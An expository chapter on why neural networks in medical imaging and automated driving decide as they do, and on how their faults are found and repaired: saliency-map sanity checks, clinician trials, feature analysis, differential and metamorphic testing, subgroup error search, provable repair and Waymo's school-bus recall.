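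For patient records, a natural rule is that the predicted risk must not fall as a laboratory value gets worse. If two patients have the same record except that the second has a worse value, the model f must satisfy f(second) ≥ f(first). Developers can build this rule into a model without needing image recognition, but it assumes that the numbers in the record mean what they appear to mean. In Caruana's pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that their heart rate was either normal or not measured. A rule that risk must not fall as a slow heart gets slower would have put these patients in the highest-risk group. The rule also requires a single direction in which a value gets worse, but many values, including heart rate, are dangerous when they are either too high or too low.

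A rule that having asthma must not lower the predicted risk would have prevented the asthma problem. That rule is easy to write in hindsight, but in the 1990s someone first had to see the pattern in a readable form to know the rule was needed. The same researchers could only guess whether pregnancy posed a similar problem.

Some partial specifications list features that must not affect the output, so nobody has to define what the disease looks like. A diagnosis should stay the same when someone swaps the lettering in the corner of the film, and the predicted risk of kidney injury should not depend on the hour printed on the blood test. Testers can check such rules on real images and records, and the experiments by DeGrave's and D'Amour's groups amount to such checks. These rules are probably the most useful specifications anyone can write for a diagnostic network today, but they only cover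 irrelevant features that somebody has thought of. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's films with black and white reversed. The wards had more pneumonia (41.1% of films against 32.8%), and a network could tell the two sources' films apart every time. Zech's team discovered the reversal only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

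## What can be known about why a network decided

People found both the asthma pattern and the reversed X-rays without looking inside a neural network. It would be better to examine the network itself to find out what its output depends on. A developer can see everything in a network, and can print out all 250,000 of PilotNet's weights, but an accident investigator couldn't learn from the printout whether, for example, the car turned because of a lane line or a shadow.

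Some models are readable by design. The model that Caruana's group fitted to the pneumonia records adds up one contribution per feature, plus some for pairs of features, and a person can plot each contribution as a curve. Suppose such a model starts a patient's log-odds of dying at −3.0. Being 80 years old adds 0.8, low blood pressure adds 0.5, and a history of asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −2.1, a risk of 10.9%. Without the asthma, the total would be −1.7, a risk of 15.4%. A doctor can see from this that the asthma term is wrong and set it to zero. The explanation is exact because the model computes its prediction from these sums alone.

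A neural network has no such list of terms. Researchers therefore add an explanation afterwards, usually a heatmap laid over the image or a sentence of text. This explanation comes from a second calculation, which can be wrong about the network. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the output.

A faithful explanation of a network's decision can look wrong and still be useful, because it can reveal that the network relied on irrelevant features. If a network diagnoses COVID-19 from the lettering on an X-ray, as the networks in DeGrave's study seemed to, a faithful heatmap highlights the lettering. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs would reassure a doctor but misrepresent how the network made the diagnosis.

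### From derivatives to a heatmap

The simplest heatmap for an image is a gradient saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S(x) is the network's output. The map holds one derivative for each input number: how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation gets all 39,600 derivatives for a PilotNet image in one backward pass. The procedure is the same as in training, except that it works out the effect of changing the pixels instead of the weights. Software then draws large derivatives as bright spots.

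For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the derivatives are w₁ and w₂. The two toy X-ray networks from the previous section would have the maps (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), where the first number is for the cloudy patch and the second is for the metal marker. The maps show a difference between the networks that no test on films from the two original hospitals could reveal.

The derivative can mislead in real networks because they contain ReLUs. In the earlier example, a unit whose sum was −0.5 output 0, and it would still output 0 if either input changed a little. So both derivatives are zero and the map is blank, even though the large second input, which has a negative weight, keeps the unit off.

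The derivative can also miss a feature's influence when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, as if x didn't matter. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline, an input that stands for the feature's absence, to the actual input, then multiplying by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output. But somebody has to choose the baseline. Black is a common choice, but on a normal chest X-ray black means air, which is itself a finding.

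Another variant, guided backpropagation, sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which makes the maps crisper. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarse blobs. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image.

### What PilotNet's maps showed

NVIDIA's engineers wanted a map they could display in a moving car. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) described a method that took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for an established alternative. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of small pictures, called feature maps, that are bright wherever the layer has detected some pattern. The method uses no derivatives and instead averages each stack into a single picture. It enlarges the deepest picture to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats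 the process with the result, layer by layer, back to the camera image. A pixel ends up bright only if every layer was active around that place.

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues applied the method to PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. On a street without lane markings, they highlighted the parked cars along the edge, and on another road, the grass verge. In one picture, they highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, was not in the training data.

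The team tested the maps on 200 images by separating the highlighted regions from the background and shifting one or the other sideways. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it much less. This is good evidence for the maps because it comes from an intervention. If the maps had been wrong, the steering would probably have followed the background instead.

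The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because the team first widened every highlighted region by 30 pixels to allow for the large patch of image that each deep unit receives. The network's input is only 66 pixels high. If the 30 pixels are pixels of that input, a single bright point grows into a block about 61 pixels across, nearly the full height of the picture. The experiment would then show only that the important things are somewhere in a large area around the highlights.

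The method also stops at the last convolutional layer, so it ignores the fully connected layers, which turn features into a steering value. Two copies of PilotNet with identical convolutional layers would produce the same map even if one steered along the lane line and the other steered into it. Even for the convolutional layers, the map is an approximation. Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's contribution using the weights along every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, but their fast method multiplies only the activity along those paths. They argue that the difference is small when the sliding grids are small.

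Such maps can still help find faults. The 2016 experiments used other steering networks, trained on public driving data. On one sharp turn with a large steering error, the map showed that the network was responding to a poor cue. In other images, it highlighted the cars ahead instead of the lane markings. An engineer who sees this has a reason to test what the network does when the car ahead leaves the road.

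### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A map that looks sensible to a person may contain no information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on trained networks, including one of the Inception-v3 design that Gulshan's team used for retinal images. They destroyed what each network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, starting with the output layer and working back towards the image. After each step they redrew the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals.

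Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed practically the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients fell in between. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost from the start, which a doctor looking only at brightness would not have noticed.

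The outline survives because integrated gradients, and the simpler practice of multiplying each derivative by its pixel, use the image's pixel values to compute the map. Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the derivative is, so a white digit on a black background always gives a digit-shaped map. The team also ran an ordinary edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

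In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The guided backpropagation maps for such a network still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same after somebody assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

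Failing these checks may be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Sanity Checks* mostly used pictures of one object, where a good map and an edge detector would both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map then had to highlight the object the network was trained to name. Maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation did so, and they differed visibly from those of a random network. This evidence gave no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. The result of a randomisation check therefore depends on the task and the images, so a method that passes on photographs of birds may still fail on mammograms.

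The same paper points out the harder problem that nobody knows the correct map for a real network and a real image. The experimenters avoided this problem in the two-object pictures by deciding which object mattered, but nobody has made that decision for a chest X-ray.

### Radiologists' outlines and doctors' decisions

Since there is no correct map to compare against, medical researchers often use a doctor's opinion instead. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods on chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines of the disease. One of their measures was intersection over union, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. This measure is strict, since two equal squares that overlap by half score only a third. All seven methods located disease significantly worse than other radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but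 it fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and on X-rays that showed several findings at once. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* concludes that the maps may not be ready for clinical use.

These results matter to anyone who wants a map to show where the disease is, but they are harder to interpret as a test of faithfulness. If a map misses the radiologist's outline, either the map is wrong about the network or the network used some other part of the film. A high score is also ambiguous, because a map that resembles an edge detector's output could score well if the disease has sharp edges.

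Weaker versions of this test are common. For *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. Ninety-three percent highlighted areas at least partly in the lungs or chest, but this is weak evidence because the lungs and chest fill most of a chest X-ray. All 100 maps came from images the network had classified correctly, so the review left out the cases where a warning would have been most useful. Even so, 9% showed signs that something irrelevant had influenced the network.

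A more practical test is whether heatmaps help doctors make better decisions, and in particular whether they protect doctors from a bad network. This matters for regulation because the FDA has asked developers to let clinicians review the logic of such software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two patients unaided and six with model predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

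| Condition | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Even 7.2 points would be less than two thirds of the loss.

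This result is striking because the heatmaps showed the fault. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians needed only to notice that bones are not evidence of pneumonia, yet seeing the heatmaps did not restore most of their lost accuracy. The participants worked through written cases on a screen, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a patient in front of them, but it isn't obvious that clinicians on a busy ward would study heatmaps more closely.

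Other experiments suggest that maps add little even when the network is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and understandability. Given the results of the Michigan experiment, high trust is not necessarily a benefit.

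In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, however, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read about 25% faster. But each radiologist assessed every scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scan a second time. A map that marks the right spot on a CT scan also helps a radiologist whether or not it accurately shows why the network made its decision.

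### Features inside the network

Heatmaps show which pixels in an image are important, but not what the network detected there. To find that out, researchers study the numbers that pass between the layers. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few items from a long list of learned patterns, called features.

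Suppose a layer outputs the two numbers (3, 1), and the list contains the features A = (1, 0), which is strong on films with cloudy lungs, and B = (1, 1), which is strong on films with a metal marker. Then (3, 1) is 2A + B. The layer's first number, 3, mixes the two features, which is why reading it directly was no help. If the final output is 0.1 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second, it is 0.8. Subtracting B from the layer's output leaves (2, 0) and lowers the final output to 0.2. Changing the network's internal state in this way and observing the result shows that the marker accounted for 0.6 of the 0.8.

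Nakka's *Mammo-SAE* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model trained on mammograms and their written reports. Some features were active in the regions that doctors had outlined as masses or suspicious calcifications. The analysis also revealed confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions, which is useful to a safety engineer because nobody had to guess them beforehand.

A person names each feature after looking at the images that activate it most, and the name may be too broad. A feature named "cloudy lung", for example, may respond only to cloudy lungs in images taken with the patient lying down. The sum of the features also only approximates the layer's output, and whatever it leaves out can still affect the diagnosis. There may be thousands of features, so somebody has to decide which ones to examine.

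### Reasons in words

Some of the newest driving systems write out their reasoning in language anyone can read. A model might write, for example, that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, so it should slow down. This text may not explain why the car acted as it did. Guan and colleagues list language-action grounding, the connection between what such a model writes and how it drives, among the field's open problems. They also ask whether the language improves driving or only improves answers to questions about driving.

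The text may contradict the trajectory, for instance by describing a stop when the planned path continues. A program can check for this, and developers can train against it, as NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) did by rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the planned movement. The text may also match the trajectory but give the wrong reason for it. For example, a model may brake because the car in front has its brake lights on, but write that it is braking for a pedestrian who is also there. No check for agreement between the text and the trajectory would detect this.

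Detecting this second failure requires removing or altering the text and checking whether the driving changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports such an experiment on models trained to reason in text and then plan. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the information about the car's own motion and route changed them a lot. The paper's hypothesis is that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. This fits de Haan's results, in which networks given a record of their own recent actions relied on it.

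This result may not extend to all such systems, because it concerns particular models trained in a particular way. A model whose plan did depend on its text would give a different result in the same experiment. But a developer who offers the text as evidence of safety should run the experiment on their own model first. Otherwise, an investigator may read a clear and sensible account that has no bearing on why the car crashed.

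### Explanations with a proof

One kind of added explanation is mathematically proven to be faithful, in a narrow sense. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses what logicians call abductive explanations. Each is a set of pixels with a guarantee that, as long as they keep their values, no change to the other pixels within a stated limit can alter the classification. The set is minimal if removing any pixel from it breaks the guarantee.

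One of the toy X-ray networks shows what this could do. It computes 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ is the cloudy patch and x₂ is the marker, and flags a patient if the result is 0.5 or above. For a patient with both, each input is 1. If the marker stays at 1 while the cloudy patch varies between 0 and 1, the output is always at least 0.8 and the patient is still flagged. If the cloudy patch stays at 1 while the marker varies, the output can fall to 0.2. The minimal explanation is therefore the marker alone, which proves that the network would flag a patient with the marker even if their lungs were clear.

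To find such a set, a program starts with every pixel fixed and releases pixels only when a verifier (a program that searches for proofs about networks) can prove that the guarantee still holds. It can't check pixels separately and then release them together. For example, if a network outputs the larger of two inputs and both are 1, lowering either one alone doesn't change the output, but lowering both to 0 drops the output to 0. An earlier method, VeriX, therefore went through the pixels in order, which is slow. Its successor, VeriX+, sped this up by testing batches. *FAME* uses rougher but much faster bounds on the output to release many pixels at once. The bounds are conservative, so the guarantee holds, but the program may keep pixels that a more exact method would have released.

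The networks are small. One reads handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels and has 20 units between its input and output layers. Another distinguishes ten kinds of traffic sign in images of 32 by 32 pixels, and for this network VeriX+ took 185 seconds on average per explanation and *FAME* took 7.4. The largest network in the paper, ResNet-2B, sorts 32-by-32 colour pictures of everyday objects into ten classes. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it, and *FAME*'s main search took about 32 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor.

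ResNet-2B's last two layers hold over 100,000 weights, which is not tiny compared with the 250,000 in the whole of PilotNet, a steering network. But PilotNet's input has about 13 times as many numbers, and Gulshan's network has 22 million weights. The explanations for ResNet-2B are also hard to use because they include more than half of the pixels on average. Depending on the settings, the refined searches removed an average of only 241 or 476 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation.

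The limit on the changes matters even more than the size. Each input in the toy example could take any value, but Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. If the toy inputs could change by only 0.05, the output would never fall below 0.95. No pixel would need to stay fixed, so the explanation would be empty and omit the marker. A proof about tiny changes in brightness does not cover what happens when a hospital stops using metal markers, since that changes some pixels from white to black.

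### Whether anyone needs the explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should not have to rely on explanations added to a network afterward. Such an explanation cannot match the network everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the network and could replace it. So it must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. She recommends models designed to be readable wherever the stakes are high, and disputes the common belief that they are less accurate, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure.

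Rudin's case for readable models is strong for patient records but much weaker for images. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s gave up a good deal of accuracy for readability, but Caruana's group later reported state-of-the-art accuracy with a readable model of patient records. In a camera image, the inputs are pixels, and a curve showing one pixel's contribution would be meaningless to a person. Researchers have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. A person can look at the matching patches, but the model doesn't show in what way they are alike. For steering, the realistic way to follow Rudin is to have one network detect lanes and cars, and to have readable rules steer. People can then inspect the rules, but the detecting network is as opaque as before.

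Like Rudin, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that added explanations are unreliable as reasons for a single decision, though they think these methods can help developers understand a system in general. A heatmap over a lung leaves the doctor to guess what the network found there, and people tend to guess that it found what they would have looked for. They differ from Rudin in concluding that patients and doctors should rely on thorough testing. The Michigan experiment, published two years later, supports their worry about explanations, although there the doctors went along with the network despite maps that pointed to the wrong place.

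The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine accepts treatments whose workings nobody understands, as long as trials show that they help. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. He added that medicine has often had convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful, so demanding explanations could lead people to choose a worse system over a better one.

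London's argument seems right about what justifies a treatment, but it is less reassuring when applied to neural networks. An aspirin tablet is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a network's performance can drop with a new camera, and a retrained network is in effect a new drug. The argument also depends on running a trial. A trial in which hospitals followed the pneumonia model would have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending asthmatics home, where some would have died. Researchers found the same fault in the readable model without harming any patient. A trial large enough to measure rare and violent failures in cars may be impractical, which would be more reason to want other kinds of evidence.

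An interpretability method would count as such evidence only if its success rate at finding faults were known. Researchers could measure that rate by training many networks, planting a shortcut in some, and counting how often people using the method correctly identify which networks have one. Suppose they catch 60% of the planted shortcuts and raise a false alarm on 10% of the sound networks. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new network contains a shortcut, a clean result lowers that to 16% (0.12 / 0.75). A method that caught 99%, with the same false alarm rate, would lower it to about half a percent. A method whose maps look the same for every network would leave it at 30%, even if the maps looked convincing.

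The measurement has to include the people who use the explanations. In the Michigan experiment, the heatmaps showed the fault but the clinicians' accuracy barely recovered, so a rate based on the maps alone would have greatly overstated their usefulness. The measurement also has to cover faults the network might really have, because a planted metal marker is easier to spot than a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals.

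An explanation does not have to be reliable to help find a fault. If a heatmap suggests that a network uses the lettering on an X-ray, an engineer can swap the lettering and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave's team did. The result is convincing even if the heatmap method fails half the time, because the engineer used the heatmap only to choose what to test.

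## How faults are found and removed

If an engineer swaps the lettering on an X-ray and the diagnosis changes, the engineer has found a fault. Removing the fault is harder, because the usual routine for debugging code relies on things a neural network doesn't have.

### A wrong unit and a missed lesion

Suppose the minimum-distance rule for following another car is written as ordinary code. The speed sensor reports miles per hour, but the programmer thinks it reports kilometres per hour and divides by 3.6 to get metres per second. When both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (44.7 miles per hour), the program converts 44.7 to 12.4, uses that speed for both cars, and calculates a safe gap of 14.8 metres, about half the correct 29.35.

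A test driver complains that the car follows too closely. An engineer reproduces the fault by feeding the recorded 44.7 into the program and getting 14.8 again. She then prints the intermediate values. Each one has a meaning, so she can compare it with what it should be, and the first wrong one is the speed. In the one line that computes the speed, she changes 3.6 to 2.237. She confirms that the gap is now right and re-runs all the older tests to check that nothing else has broken. She can also list the code that depends on the speed, and the change can't have affected the rest.

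Suppose a network like Gulshan's misses eyes whose main sign of disease is new vessels, the fragile blood vessels that grow in advanced retinopathy. This fault is as easy to reproduce as one in ordinary code, since the same photograph gives the same output every time. But it can't be traced to a line of code, because millions of weights contributed to the output and no weight has a correct value to compare it with. Backpropagation can calculate how to change each weight to raise the output for this photograph, but the result is 22 million small adjustments, which don't show where the fault is.

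The cause may also lie outside the network. The training photographs may have included very few such eyes, the graders may have overlooked the vessels, or shrinking the photographs to the network's input size may have erased the vessels. Each cause needs a different repair. To tell them apart, the engineer has to experiment by having specialists regrade the images, using larger images, or retraining with more examples.

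Such a fault is easy to overlook because a network can have it and still detect most diseased images. At its high-sensitivity threshold, Gulshan's network missed 17 of the 683 diseased images in the larger test set, a sensitivity of 97.5%. If seven of the 683 had shown mainly new vessels, all seven could have been among the 17 it missed.

### Searching without an answer key

Comparing outputs with labels finds faults only on images that somebody has labelled. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a search that needs no new labels. It looks for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree, since at least one network is then probably wrong. In steering, though, both may be right, because one network may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. According to the survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), programmers had already used this method on ordinary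 software when nobody could say what the correct output was.

With two networks A and B, the search starts from an image on which they agree and changes it so as to increase

F_A(x) − λ₁F_B(x) + λ₂f(x)

where F_A and F_B are the networks' scores for the answer they agreed on, f is the output of some unit that no test has switched on yet, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The program uses backpropagation to find which way to change each pixel.

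The toy X-ray networks from earlier show how this can expose a shortcut. One computes 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and the other 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ is the cloudy patch and x₂ the metal marker. Both output 1 for a film that has both features. With λ₁ = 1 and no third term, the search increases 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. It can't raise x₁ any further, so it fades the marker, although it wasn't programmed to target markers. Once x₂ drops below 0.375, the second network's output falls below the threshold of 0.5 and the two networks disagree.

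The driving networks in the *DeepXplore* experiments were variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2. In one example, a network correctly turned left for a picture of a bend, but turned right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker version. The method looks for disagreements between networks, so it can't find faults that they share. For example, networks trained on the same photographs, with the same few examples of new vessels, may all miss new vessels.

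*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) replaced the second network with a rule. Fog doesn't change where the road goes, so the steering for a foggy picture should be about the same as for the clear one. The team altered recorded frames by changing the brightness, blurring, shifting and rotating them, and adding artificial rain and fog. They counted an error whenever a steering network broke the rule

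(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ is the recorded steering angle, θ′ is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is its mean squared error on the unaltered ones. If a network is typically off by 2 degrees, the MSE is about 4, and with λ = 4 the test flags any error of more than 4 degrees.

The team found thousands of such errors in three networks from a public competition. That number depends on λ, and the rule is only roughly right for some of the changes. Shifting a picture sideways, for example, should change the steering, as it did in PilotNet's training. The tests also used recorded frames, so they couldn't show whether a car would have recovered from the error a moment later.

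*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) applies fuzzing, the old practice of feeding a program randomly altered inputs until it crashes, to neural networks. The tool randomly changes an image and keeps the result for further changes if it puts the network into a new internal state. A state counts as new if the list of numbers in a chosen layer is further than a set distance from every list seen so far. For example, if the set distance is 1 and the only earlier image gave (3, 1), the tool discards an image that gives (3.1, 1), which is 0.1 away, and keeps one that gives (1, 4), which is 3.6 away.

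This method suits faults that a program can recognise by itself. The tool found inputs that made a network's arithmetic break down and return "not a number". It also found digits that a network classified differently after its designers stored its numbers less precisely to save memory. Such compression is common in networks that run on small computers in cars or cameras, so the second kind of fault matters in practice. Neither kind includes confident but wrong diagnoses.

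### Why neuron coverage lost support

*DeepXplore* and *DeepTest* both judged how thoroughly they had tested a network by its neuron coverage, the share of its units that at least one test covers. A test covers a unit if it pushes the unit's output above a chosen threshold, according to the definition repeated in *RobOT* (2021). Neuron coverage was modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Images generated by *DeepXplore* reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked images.

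Code coverage is a sensible minimum because a line no test has run could contain any mistake. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to the units of a neural network, because a unit performs the same weighted sum for every image, and whether its output is right depends on what the other units do with it. The toy network that relies on the marker has only one unit, so testing it on a single film with a marker gives 100% coverage and reveals nothing about the shortcut.

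Researchers responded with finer measures, such as DeepGauge, which also checked whether the tests had pushed units towards the extremes of their range. *RobOT* lists later tools that used DeepGauge's measures to guide their searches. But in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that with higher coverage, the tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural, and drew answers from the networks that fell into fewer classes. This is fairly strong evidence against coverage as a goal, although coverage may still help to keep a set of tests varied.

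By 2025 and 2026, engineers working on automated driving had come to rely more on testing the whole system. They run the software in a simulator, vary a scene by making another car cut in earlier or the road wetter, and direct the search towards versions that end in a collision or a near miss. Generative models such as Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) can produce camera video of scenes that nobody has filmed, but engineers then have to check that an apparent fault wasn't caused by something unrealistic in the generated video. Companies also search the records of cars in service. These scenes are real, but any fault found this way is already present in cars on the road.

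### Groups of patients with high error

To find out that a network misses new blood vessels, an engineer needs to compare its error rates between groups of patients, because changing the weather in a picture won't reveal this fault. If the records describe each patient, a program can try every group. Twenty attributes with five values each give 100 groups defined by one attribute and 4,750 defined by two, and a computer can calculate all their error rates in moments.

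Searching many groups of patients for high error rates produces false alarms. Suppose a network's error rate is 10% for everybody, and a program checks 200 separate groups of 50 patients. Chance alone gives a group ten or more errors about 2.5% of the time, so around five groups will seem to have at least double the normal rate. Engineers have to check each suspicious group on new patients, and for a rare lesion there may be no new patients to check.

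Often the records don't mention the feature that matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.87 overall. After a radiologist sorted the X-rays by hand, the researchers found that the AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest tube (the shortcut that Zech's team had described) and 0.77 for those who didn't.

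Some programs look for such groups without being told what the images in them have in common. They describe each image by a list of numbers taken from a network, then look for clusters of similar images with many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few methods with a measured success rate. Its designers tested it on 1,235 groups prepared in advance, and it correctly identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Finding no group with such a program is therefore weak evidence that none exists, but a group it does find takes little work to check.

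### Retraining and what it breaks

The usual repair is to collect more examples of whatever the network gets wrong and train it again. For the missed vessels, that means finding more images of eyes with new vessels, having specialists grade them, and keeping some out of training to test the repair. The images used in training can't show whether the repair worked, because the network may have memorised them.

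Engineers can retrain a network from scratch or fine-tune it, which means continuing from the existing weights with small steps. Fine-tuning takes less computation and usually changes the network less. Both can cause a regression, a new failure in something that used to work, because the network uses the same weights for every image. Suppose the old network makes 100 errors on 1,000 test images and the new one makes 80. If the update corrected 50 of the old errors, it must also have introduced 30 new ones, so 30 patients who would have had the right diagnosis now get the wrong one.

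Retraining a network from scratch can change where it fails, even with the same data, as D'Amour's kidney networks showed. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes how a more accurate version can make a person and program less accurate together, because people have learned when to trust the old version and the new one fails in different places.

Developers reduce regressions by mixing old examples in with the new ones, or by adding a penalty during training for each answer that was right before and is wrong now. They then compare the old and new versions image by image and group by group. But an engineer who fixes a unit conversion in ordinary software can list the code that the fix might affect, whereas updating a network could change its answer for any possible image, so the old test results no longer strictly apply.

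### Repair with a guarantee

Another approach treats the repair as a mathematical problem: find the smallest change to the weights that gives the right answer for every input on a list. Consider again the toy network that computes 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and flags a patient at 0.5 or above. It misses a patient with a cloudy lung and no marker. Putting that patient on the list, along with one who has both features, gives the constraints

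w₁ ≥ 0.5 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.5

The smallest change that satisfies both is to raise w₁ from 0.2 to 0.5 and leave w₂ unchanged. Both patients on the list are now certain to get the right answer.

The repair guarantees nothing about patients who are not on the list. A healthy patient whose film has a marker still scores 0.8, so the shortcut is as strong as before. Another healthy patient has a faint patch (0.3) and a half-cropped marker (0.5). The old weights gave 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 and cleared this patient, but the new ones give 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, so the repair has created a false alarm. If someone thought to add the first patient to the list, with a required score of at most 0.4, w₂ would fall to 0.4 and both results would be correct.

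In a real network the constraints are more complicated, because changing a weight in one layer can switch ReLUs on or off in later layers. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this by keeping two copies of the network. The old weights determine which ReLUs are on, and the new weights compute the values. If only one layer changes, the output is a weighted sum of that layer's new weights, so a standard method called linear programming can find the smallest change to the layer that satisfies every constraint, or prove that none exists. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need for two copies.

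The list can include some infinite sets of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a digit-reading network for every picture on the line between a clear digit and one particular foggy version of it, so the guarantee covers every degree of that fog on that digit, but not another digit in the same fog. If the list contains 50 photographs of new vessels, the repaired network will get all 50 right, but its performance on other eyes still has to be tested in the ordinary way. A provable repair is therefore best suited to a few inputs that the network must never get wrong again, such as the scenes of past accidents.

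### The school buses

The best-documented recent repair in driving concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In the autumn of 2025, its driverless cars were stopping for school buses with flashing red lights, then driving past them before the lights went off. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

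The fault was a regression, introduced by a release dated 20 August 2025 that most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way. Waymo did not state whether the new prediction method was a neural network. But its software has a separate stage for predicting what others will do, so its engineers had intermediate results to check, whereas an end-to-end steering network would have given them only a steering command.

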